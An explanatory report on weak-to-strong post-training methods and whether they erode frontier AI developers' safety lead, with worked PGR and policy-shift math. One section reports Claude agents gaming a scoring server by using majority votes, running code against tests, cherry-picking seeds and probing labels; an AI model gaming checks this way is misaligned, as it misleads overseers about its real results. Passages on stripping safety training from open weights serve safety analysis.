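# Cheap post-training from weak supervisors and the safety lead of frontier developers

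## The argument that cheap post-training erodes the lead

Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two phases. They first train it on an enormous amount of text, then train it further to answer questions, work through problems and refuse some requests. The second phase, called post-training, accounts for much of the difference between the best models and the rest, and the leading companies spend heavily on it. Since 2023 researchers have been testing a cheaper method, in which a small and fairly weak model supplies the training signal for a much larger one. If this works well enough, a developer far behind the leaders could take a large model that someone else has published and draw out much of the performance the leaders paid for, with or without the safety measures. The worry is that this would erode the leaders' "safety lead", a phrase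 with at least three meanings.

### Pre-training and post-training

In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a model and adjust it to predict what comes next. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and lasts weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal but is awkward to use because it only continues text. Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave only the name and the dates of the two terms.

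Post-training combines three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts with good answers and adjust it to make those answers more likely, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Preference tuning works on whole responses. People, or a model trained to imitate their judgments, mark one answer as better than another, and training pushes the model toward the better answer and away from the worse one. In the newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes the accepted kind more likely. Nobody has to write example answers, but the model has to make a great many attempts, which takes computing power.

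The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example of training costs because the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published every stage of their development. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days of pre-training and 9 of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 chips, for roughly $2.75 million in all. Post-training's share can be much smaller when measured in arithmetic operations. A breakdown in *mSFT* (2026) puts it at between 0.3 and 0.5 percent of the total for OLMo 2, the previous generation. Lambert estimates about 5 percent for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and expects the share to keep growing.

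These figures understate what cheaper post-training could save, because they cover the training runs but leave out much of what goes into them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generating synthetic training data for the Olmo 3 family took about 4.9 million chip-hours, while the whole 56-day training period comes to about 1.4 million. (The data came from slower chips, so the two counts do not compare hour for hour.) The figures also leave out the labor of writing examples and judging answers, and the research needed to find a recipe, which Ettinger and colleagues expressly exclude from their timeline. A weak supervisor would do much of the work of producing examples and judgments.

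*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), calls post-training design a central source of capability differences among frontier systems. There is some dispute about why it has such a large effect. According to what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, the ability is mostly in the base model and post-training brings it out. Lambert compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis. The team gets a new one each year, then finds most of its speed during the season by working on everything around it. When the Allen Institute redid only the post-training of a small model called OLMoE, the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. The case for weak supervisors relies on the elicitation theory, because a supervisor that only has to bring out an ability may not need to have it.

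### Weak supervisors and stronger teachers

Anyone who wants to post-train a large model without paying for pre-training needs an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a model whose parameters are publicly available for download. The training data and code usually stay private. A company can release the weights of a closed model at any time, but it cannot recall copies that people already have.

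Suppose, then, that someone downloads a large base model and wants it to solve algebra problems. They have a thousand problems and no answer key. They ask a small model for the answers, and it gets 60 percent right. If they train the large model on those answers and it merely imitates them, it will score about 60 percent too, and make the small model's mistakes. Suppose it scores 75 percent instead. The student has then ended up better than its weak supervisor, and researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it against what the student would have reached with a correct answer key. Say that is 90 percent. The distance from supervisor to ceiling is 30 points, weak supervision closed 15 of them, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) is one half:

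PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

The numbers are invented, but OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reported the effect in real models. GPT-4 trained under a GPT-2-level supervisor reached close to GPT-3.5-level performance.

If a leading company's best model, which gets 95 percent of the problems right, replaces the small model, training on its answers is distillation, and the student is imitating something better than itself. Faithful copying, which was a problem with the weak supervisor, is now an advantage. But someone must already have built the stronger teacher, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, distillation can spread advanced capabilities but cannot directly advance the frontier. The student's developer also needs access to the teacher, which the company that owns it can try to cut off. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*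 (2026) describes such an effort and accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts. No company can cut off access to a small open-weight model running on the user's own machine.

### Three meanings of "safety lead"

In the plainest sense, a developer's lead is in capability. Its models can do things that others' models cannot yet do, and people usually express the distance in months. A lead in safeguards is separate. Safeguards include the filters, monitoring and account controls around a deployed model, as well as safety training, which is post-training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Only the safety training is contained in the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can often undo it.

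The open-weight model GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows the capability lead shrinking while the gap in safeguards stays wide. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 performs about as well on hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive-cyber and dual-use-biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. This gap in safeguards offers little reassurance, because a company's safeguards restrain only the people who use that company's models.

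A lead can also give a developer time to hold a model back for testing or fixes without a rival overtaking it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, provided two conditions are met. Anthropic must have, or be about to have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. It must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

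Earlier versions had no such condition. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now describes a collective action problem in which a developer that stops alone lets those with the weakest protections set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

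Anthropic's *2028* (2026) connects the three meanings by arguing that a neck-and-neck race pushes companies to release models without prudent safety measures, and that the United States and its allies should therefore secure a capability lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic would gain commercially from the restrictions on Chinese rivals that it recommends, and a company that is months ahead may use the time to increase capability instead of safety. The connection is still plausible, though limited. AISI writes of "preparation time" for a different group, the defenders who can use the best closed models to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without the safeguards.

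### The argument, premise by premise

1. Weak supervisors recover most of what costly post-training gives.
2. Developers outside the leading companies have the base models and the hardware this needs.
3. The recovered abilities include dangerous ones, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon.
4. Safety training does not come along unless the person training the model wants it.
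5. The law does not catch the activity.

Conclusion: the leading developers' safety lead shrinks.

The performance gap recovered is the obvious measure of "most" in premise 1, provided the ceiling is the kind of post-training the leaders actually do. The premise would fail if recovery were high on short questions with single answers but low on long tasks that involve tools and many steps. It would also fail if frontier post-training created abilities that the base model lacked. Lambert concedes that the elicitation theory is likely to hold only for lighter recipes, not for the compute-intensive training that frontier models now receive. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish training that improves behavior already within a model's reach from training that brings new behavior within reach. A weak supervisor could more plausibly provide the first kind of training than the second.

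Premise 2 would be false if good base models, or the means to train them, were scarce. Developers do not always publish their base models. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model from China's Alibaba, has no released base version. If most developers withheld theirs, followers would have to start from models that someone had already post-trained. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. If they are right, premise 2 is false for a lone hobbyist but may still be true for a second-tier laboratory or a government.

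A good average score does not establish premise 3. A weak supervisor that can mark algebra may be unable to judge a laboratory protocol, and post-training cannot draw out knowledge that developers kept out of the base model's training data. If the finished version of an open-weight model already helps with an attack and refuses nothing, cheap post-training of the same model adds danger only where it makes the model more capable than the finished version. The premise would be false if dangerous skills lagged well behind harmless ones under weak supervision, or if they never exceeded those of models people can already download.

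Premise 4 depends heavily on where the training starts. A base model has no safety training to lose, but Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a finished model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken the safety training it has had. Evidence against the premise would be students that pick up refusals from a weak supervisor without anyone intending to teach them, or safety training that survives later fine-tuning, including by someone trying to remove it. The premise could also be true but matter less than it seems, because weak supervision may make safety training cheap too, and a follower with paying customers might well want it.

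Some AI laws impose duties only above a compute threshold, measured in training operations (FLOP). Premise 5 relies on the fact that post-training another developer's model adds little to that count. The premise would be false if the law counted the base model's training compute toward the modifier's total, or if duties depended on a model's capabilities or its release. It would still hold in practice if a rule covered post-training but no regulator had the means to enforce it.

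Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion needs another assumption, because a method that is cheap for followers is also cheap for leaders, who can spend the savings on further training. The capability lead narrows only if the cost of post-training was holding followers back more than leaders, or if the method stops helping near the frontier. The leaders' safeguards would be as good as before, though they would cover a smaller share of the world's dangerous capability. How much time a leader has for safety work depends on its nearest rival. A company racing another frontier laboratory already has little, whatever a developer six months behind does with a downloaded model.

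## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels and reasoning

Weak-to-strong training began as safety research. People steer today's models by judging their answers, and in 2023 a team at OpenAI wanted to know whether that would still work once models could do things that people cannot judge. No such models existed, so the team used a small model to stand in for the human and a large one for the future model. The same experiments also measure how much of a large model's ability poor supervision can bring out, which matters to a developer who wants cheap post-training.

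### The 2023 experiment

OpenAI used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pre-training compute of the smallest. For each pairing, the researchers trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on questions with correct answers and collected its answers to new questions. They then trained a large model, the student, on those answers. They also trained a second copy of the large model on correct answers, and its performance served as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

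The team tested three kinds of task. On 22 sets of language questions, all converted to two-way choices, large students had a PGR above 0.2 even with the weakest supervisors, and the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people had preferred, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

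In the well-known result, a GPT-2-level supervisor brought GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5 level on the language questions. This required adding a "confidence loss" to the training, which rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In its announcement, OpenAI placed the resulting model somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and acknowledged that the method still did not work on the ChatGPT preferences.

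The failure at predicting people's preferences matters more to the argument about cheap post-training than the success on two-way benchmark questions, because developers post-train chatbots partly by predicting preferences, not by answering such questions. The ceiling was also modest, because it was the same model trained on the same narrow task with correct labels, which is far less than a leading company does to a finished product. The method still needed correct answers, since the weak supervisor had learned each task from them.

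EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, reproduced OpenAI's basic effect. It used a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series to supervise Meta's Llama 3 8B and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was any gap to recover. Its attempts to improve on the effect were less successful. The confidence loss helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, too weak a result to rule out chance, and OpenAI's own curves suggest that the loss does little for models of this size. EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training data, and tried dropping the tenth of the labels that least matched patterns in the student's internal activations, but neither method helped consistently.

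### Why a student can beat its supervisor

Students avoid many of their supervisors' mistakes because they already know a lot from pre-training and because training is short. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as favorable or unfavorable and misreads the sarcastic ones. A large base model can already tell sarcasm from praise, because the difference helps it predict text, but it doesn't already know how a small model misreads sentences. It can therefore match most of the labels soonest by sorting the reviews by what they mean, and a short training run ends before it learns the exceptions.

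OpenAI's measurements fit this account. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. When the gap between the two models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as the student began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the performance gap recovered (PGR), but identifying that moment requires correct answers.

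The supervisor may also know things that the student does not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses complementary knowledge to explain how a student that scores 60 percent can learn from a supervisor that scores 70 and end up at 75. Each model is right about some questions that the other gets wrong, so the student's gain does not depend on accuracy alone. The paper examines this in 12 pairs of open models on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, using the similarity between supervisor and student to predict the gain.

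For a simplified kind of student, the mechanism has an exact form. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, consider a student that finds the closest fit to its labels within a fixed family of functions, and measure error as the average squared distance from the truth. The supervisor's error then splits into a part the student is able to reproduce and a part that it is not:

supervisor's error = reproducible part + irreproducible part

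student's error = floor + reproducible part

The floor is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. As an invented example, suppose the supervisor's error is 10, the student can reproduce 3 of that, and the floor is 2. The student's error is then 3 + 2 = 5. The student has a lower error than its supervisor whenever the part it cannot reproduce is larger than the floor. Fine-tuning a whole language model does not follow these equations, but they show how a student can inherit some errors and filter out others without being told which are which.

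### Nine Claude agents and a PGR of 0.97

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) revisited the kind of task on which OpenAI had done worst, predicting which of two chat replies is better. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open-weight models. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23.

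They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and access to a remote server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions the agent submitted. After five more days and 800 combined hours of work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but they still got almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic's own summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

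Most of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe use the strong model's own knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One reached 0.75 by keeping the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already groups similar cases. EleutherAI had tried a similar method without success but had dropped far fewer labels. Another method, which reached 0.93, searched the strong model's activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones and gave more weight to labels that agreed with it. A much simpler method reached 0.68 by training first on the labels the supervisor was most confident about.

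The results on other tasks were uneven. The researchers applied two of the methods to judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct, retuning only the methods' settings. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which are much less accurate for code.

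The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to pick it, which bypassed the supervisor. On the programming task, an agent ran the code against tests to get the answers. Others tried many random seeds and kept the ones that happened to score well, or flipped one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it found. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which the agents could use to tune their methods. The 0.97 is therefore the top score from a long search with feedback. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence that the method works, because the agents had not developed the method on that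 data.

In the only trial on a commercial model, the researchers tested one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of preferences about how helpful replies were. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, the method tested was one that had scored 0.78. The winning method therefore has no reported trial at that scale. Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the base model, whose preferences between pairs of replies were too weak to correct the labels when they asked it for a one-letter choice. They suspect that letting it reason first would help, which is plausible but untested.

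The $18,000 paid for finding a recipe that teaches a four-billion-parameter model to choose between two replies, not for post-training a strong model. A developer would still have to train an assistant against those choices, a step that was not part of this study or OpenAI's. But Anthropic released the code and the data, so nobody has to pay for the search again.

### Learning from a weak model's reasoning

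A label gives the student little beyond the answer, while a written solution also shows how to work toward one. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had small models write solutions to competition mathematics problems, then fine-tuned larger models to imitate the text. They used the same large model after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as their ceiling. This is closer to what leading developers do than training on correct labels, although the models came from a public research collection and had trained only on mathematics.

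Their headline figure is that weak supervision recovers about 94 percent of what reinforcement learning achieves. It comes from a benchmark called MATH, with a 7-billion-parameter student and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher scores 59.0 percent, the student 79.0 after imitating it, and the student after reinforcement learning 80.2:

(79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 20.0 / 21.2 = 0.94

Training the student this way was about 25 times faster than reinforcement learning. The same student's results also depended heavily on its teacher and on which solutions it learned from.

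| What the 7B student learned from | Student's score on MATH (%) | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 60.2 | – |
| Its own reinforcement learning | 80.2 | the ceiling |
| 1.5B teacher (scores 59.0), correct solutions only | 79.0 | 94% |
| 1.5B teacher, all solutions | 71.2 | 58% |
| 1.5B teacher, wrong solutions only | 70.2 | 53% |
| 0.5B teacher (scores 32.2), correct solutions only | 69.2 | 77% |
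| 0.5B teacher, all solutions | 52.0 | 41% |

A student can gain ten points from solutions that all reach the wrong answer. It seems to learn a way of working through problems. In one problem that Yuan and colleagues print in full, the untrained student writes a short answer of 307 tokens and gets it wrong. The teacher sets the problem out properly over 1,038 tokens but makes an arithmetic error. After training, the student follows a similar layout, does the arithmetic correctly and gets the right answer. A larger teacher does not make up for lacking this habit. The student of a 32-billion-parameter teacher that had not learned to reason at length scored 67.2, four points below the student of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that had.

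That teacher had already been trained with reinforcement learning by someone else, and Yuan and colleagues downloaded it ready-made. Their method still depends on reinforcement learning, but on a much smaller model, where it takes less computing power. The best variant also needs an answer key to pick out the correct solutions, as reinforcement learning does, so it saves computing power but still requires known answers. Later methods compare the small model before and after its reinforcement learning and transfer the difference.

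The last row of the table shows a weakness in the measure. Training on everything the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher wrote lowered the student's score from 60.2 to 52.0, yet this counts as recovering 41 percent of the gap because the formula starts from the teacher's very low score. Someone who has downloaded a large model cares about how much that model improves. Measured from the student's own starting score, the headline result is still 94 percent (18.8 points out of 20.0), but the 41 percent becomes minus 41 percent.

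The evidence beyond MATH is weaker. On a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the student taught by the weak model scored 62.5 percent and the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 57.5, a difference of two questions out of 40. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the student rose from 14 percent to 33. Guessing would score about 25 percent, since each question has four options, so much of the gain may come from learning to finish with an answer in the expected form.

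### Unfamiliar data

In most of these experiments, the supervisor had already trained on the kind of question it went on to label. A developer trying to draw out a skill that has little training data would not have that advantage. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in 19 ways. The strong student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of corruption. The PGR averaged 0.02 on wildlife pictures from new cameras, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from new periods, compared with about 0.6 when the images were of the familiar kind.

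Text models did better, with a PGR of at least 0.11 in every experiment. The PGR was highest, at 0.50, for judging the tone of product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers. The medical test is more relevant to the worry about dangerous skills because it is the only one that requires specialist knowledge. A half-billion-parameter supervisor was trained on Indian medical exams and then labeled questions from American ones, where it scored 25.7 percent. A 70-billion-parameter medical model trained on its labels scored 27.6 percent, compared with 36.4 percent when trained on correct labels, which is a PGR of 0.18. The weak labels drew out some of the large model's knowledge but left most of it unused.

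Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors at once. It starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, then adjusts each supervisor's weight while the student trains. The most accurate supervisor usually ends up with the most weight, even though the method uses no correct labels. With three supervisors, RAVEN raised the average PGR on the image tasks from 0.02 to 0.16. For one pair of models on the product reviews, the PGR rose from 0.30 to 0.86. On the medical questions with the 70-billion-parameter student, it rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Reweighting helps when at least one supervisor is good at the subject, and the supervisors for the medical questions all performed close to chance.

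### Telling good labels from bad

If wrong labels are the problem, an obvious remedy is to remove them. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict, from the weak model's internal activations at the end of each answer, whether the answer is correct. The network learns from questions with known answers on one benchmark, then scores the weak model's answers on another. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

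Filtering helps more when unfiltered labels work poorly. When a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model supervised a 13-billion-parameter one on general-knowledge questions, unfiltered labels produced 12 percent of the improvement that correct labels would have given, and filtered labels produced 96 percent. On competition mathematics, filtered labels from a model that could solve only 4 percent of the test problems raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score from 18.9 to 26.6 percent. The student would have reached 27.4 percent with correct labels, but it reached 26.0 percent with unfiltered ones, so filtering added only 0.6 percentage points.

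Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the untrained student's score, which is wise because a student can outscore its supervisor before training. One of their students, with 14 billion parameters, scored 79.4 percent on the general-knowledge questions before any training, while its supervisor scored 52.6 and the ceiling was 87.0. By OpenAI's formula, that untrained student had already recovered 78 percent of the gap between its supervisor's score and the ceiling.

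In a chained version of the method, tested on chess puzzles, each student became the supervisor of a larger one. The final model solved 48 percent of the puzzles, compared with 44 percent when the smallest model taught it directly and 40 percent when it learned from the same number of official solutions. Training on the filtered labels can beat training on official solutions because the filter favors easier puzzles, which seem to make better lessons for some students, and because a few of the moves it kept were stronger than the official solution. The filter worked across benchmarks with the same format but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

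A weak model may be more useful as a critic than as a source of answers. In Jin, Li and colleagues' *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the strong model attempts a task, the weak one comments, and the strong one revises. Training then teaches the strong model to do as well without the comment. On an instruction-following test, this raised the score of Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 from 61.6 to 68.7 percent. On science questions, a smaller Qwen model rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7, then fell to 39.3 by the end of training.

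Bad criticism can make a strong model's answers worse. When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, Phi-4 answered 68 percent of science questions correctly at least once in four tries, down from 75 percent with no criticism. On the instruction-following test, it still did much better than on its first attempts, even with the worst comments. Some of that improvement probably comes from having a second try, but the researchers did not test how well the strong model revised its work without any comment. For training, they kept only comments that led to a correct revision, which again requires knowing the correct answer.

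Li and Cai prove that the most accurate of several supervisors can be the wrong one to choose, because only errors that the student can reproduce make the student worse. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also prove that it is impossible in general to tell which supervisor is better from unlabeled data alone, however much there is, although a small number of correct labels may be enough. The theory covers only simple linear students, and the experiments use synthetic data.

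The practical methods also need known answers or a way to check them. Yuan and colleagues sort solutions with an answer key, the trust function is trained on questions with known answers, and a server marked the work of Claude's agents. In mathematics and programming, correct answers are plentiful or a computer can check them, but checking whether the weak model was right about a laboratory protocol may require running the experiment.

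## Training a strong model on the difference between two weak models

A student that imitates a weak model for too long starts to learn its mistakes. Since 2025 several research groups have tried to avoid this by training the student on the difference between two weak models, one better than the other. Suppose both weak models are poor at arithmetic, but only the better one checks its sums. A student that already calculates better than either can still learn from this difference to check its own sums.

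### Preferring a weak answer to a weaker one

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took a public collection of paired answers and removed every answer from models about as good as Meta's Llama 3.2 3B or better. They used the rest to train Llama 3.1 8B, which is stronger than any of the models that wrote the remaining answers. Training it to imitate the better answer in each pair lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Preference tuning on the same pairs raised the average slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

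In a toy experiment, Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer when asked to include them. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word in bold. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model seems to learn from the comparison which way to change but not when to stop, which helps only when more really is better.

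The main experiment used Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's family of post-trained Llama models. For the preference tuning, the institute had collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from models that included some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score the answers. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but took every preferred answer from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge. When they checked this assumption, GPT-4o agreed 80.5 percent of the time. The 8B model's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the Allen Institute's own preference-tuned version. Both teams tried several random seeds and kept the best, so it is safest to treat the two results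 as tied.

The experiment replaced only one stage of post-training. The starting model had already learned from human and GPT-4o answers, and Alibaba had already post-trained the two small Qwen models. The 3B model also matched its student's average of 57.5 and scored 63.1 to the student's 31.2 on the MATH benchmark, so it was not clearly the weaker model. Other pairs provide a cleaner test. Qwen 2.5 1.5B averages only 45.8, but training the student to prefer its answers over those of the 0.5B version still raised the student's average to 59.3. With Llama 3.2 3B and 1B as the pair, the student's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 76.0 to 81.5, although the better small model scored only 75.7.

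Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o scoring the answers from 1 to 5. The benefit grew with the gap in score between preferred and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55, then leveled off. Once the preferred answers were as good as the student's own, making them better added little. The student got worse when trained to prefer the 72B model's answers over those of the 32B or the 14B. All three models are much stronger than the student, and the researchers suspect that training it away from the rejected answers also trained it away from good behavior.

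For a much simpler kind of model, they prove that the difference can help even when both teachers are worse than the student. Each model in the proof sorts inputs into two classes and amounts to an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The closer its arrow points to the correct direction, the more often it is right. Take one teacher that is right 70 percent of the time and another that is right 60 percent of the time:

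better teacher = 0.59 × correct direction + its errors

worse teacher = 0.31 × correct direction + its errors

difference = 0.28 × correct direction + difference in errors

Preference training moves the student along the difference between the two weak models. This adds some error, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, random errors are almost at right angles to the student's own, so a short training run improves the student overall. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs with random errors improve a student that is already right 80 percent of the time. Real small models, however, learn from much the same text as the student, so their errors are not random. If the better model shares more of the student's mistakes than the worse one does, preferring it will reinforce those mistakes.

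The student can also learn other differences between the two small models. On six tests of refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals), training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs lowered the student's average score from 93.2 to 85.5, while training on the Allen Institute's data lowered it to 87.3. The 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student learned this weakness from the pairs.

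### The policy shift

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare a small model with an earlier version of itself to get a training signal for every token. A preference pair, by contrast, does not show which of an answer's hundreds of tokens made it better.

Feng and colleagues start from ordinary on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a solution, the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Training keeps changing the student until the two models agree completely, so a weak teacher can at best produce a weak student. They tried this on R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distilling its much larger R1. It scored 56.7 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with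 30 problems. After it was trained to match JustRL-1.5B, a small model that scores 51.3 percent, its score fell to about 50 percent.

JustRL-1.5B began as R1-Distill-1.5B, which scores 28.5, and gained nearly 23 points from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Direct On-Policy Distillation tries to pass on that improvement without the small model's other limitations. Write pre(y) and post(y) for the probability that the small model gives answer y to some question before and after its reinforcement learning. The policy shift is

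shift(y) = log post(y) − log pre(y) = log [post(y) / pre(y)]

The difference is positive for answers that training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. The small model's preferences from before training cancel out.

Under one common form of reinforcement learning, the shift is also a stand-in for the reward. In this form, training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

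average reward − β × average of log [new(y) / pre(y)]

Here new(y) is the probability under the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The best possible result, with r(y) as the reward for answer y, is

post(y) = pre(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that nothing does better, solve this equation for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

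β log Z − β × average of log [new(y) / post(y)]

The first term is fixed. The average is itself a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when new(y) equals post(y) for every answer. Taking logarithms of the best result then gives

shift(y) = r(y)/β − log Z

For any one question, β and Z are the same for every answer, so the shift equals the reward up to a scale and a constant, and ranks the answers in the same order. The two versions of the small model together therefore contain a usable copy of the reward, even without the checker or answer key that produced it. Direct preference optimization, which Geng and colleagues used for their preference tuning, applies the same identity in the other direction to train a model from preferences without first building a separate reward model.

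The remaining step is to train the large student with the shift as its reward and a penalty, of strength α, for moving away from its own starting point. This is the same kind of problem, so it has the same kind of solution:

student(y) ∝ start(y) × [post(y) / pre(y)]^(1/α)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Replacing the ratio with the reward turns the right-hand side into start(y) × e^(r(y)/(αβ)), up to a constant. In the ideal case, the student ends up as if it had been trained directly with reinforcement learning on the small model's reward.

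The same formula works for a single token. In this invented example, the models are partway through a solution, there are three options for the next word, and α is 1.

| Next word | Small model before | Small model after | After ÷ before | Student at the start | Student after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "therefore" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| "wait" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
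| "answer" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the student's starting probabilities by the ratios gives 0.58, 0.60 and 0.07, and dividing each by their sum, 1.25, gives the last column. Reinforcement learning made the small model more likely to write "wait" and reconsider, and the student now does so more often than the small model. Copying the small model would have raised the student's probability of "answer" from 0.10 to 0.20, although reinforcement learning had made the small model less likely to write it. A larger α keeps the student closer to its starting probabilities, so with α at 2, "wait" would rise only to 0.32.

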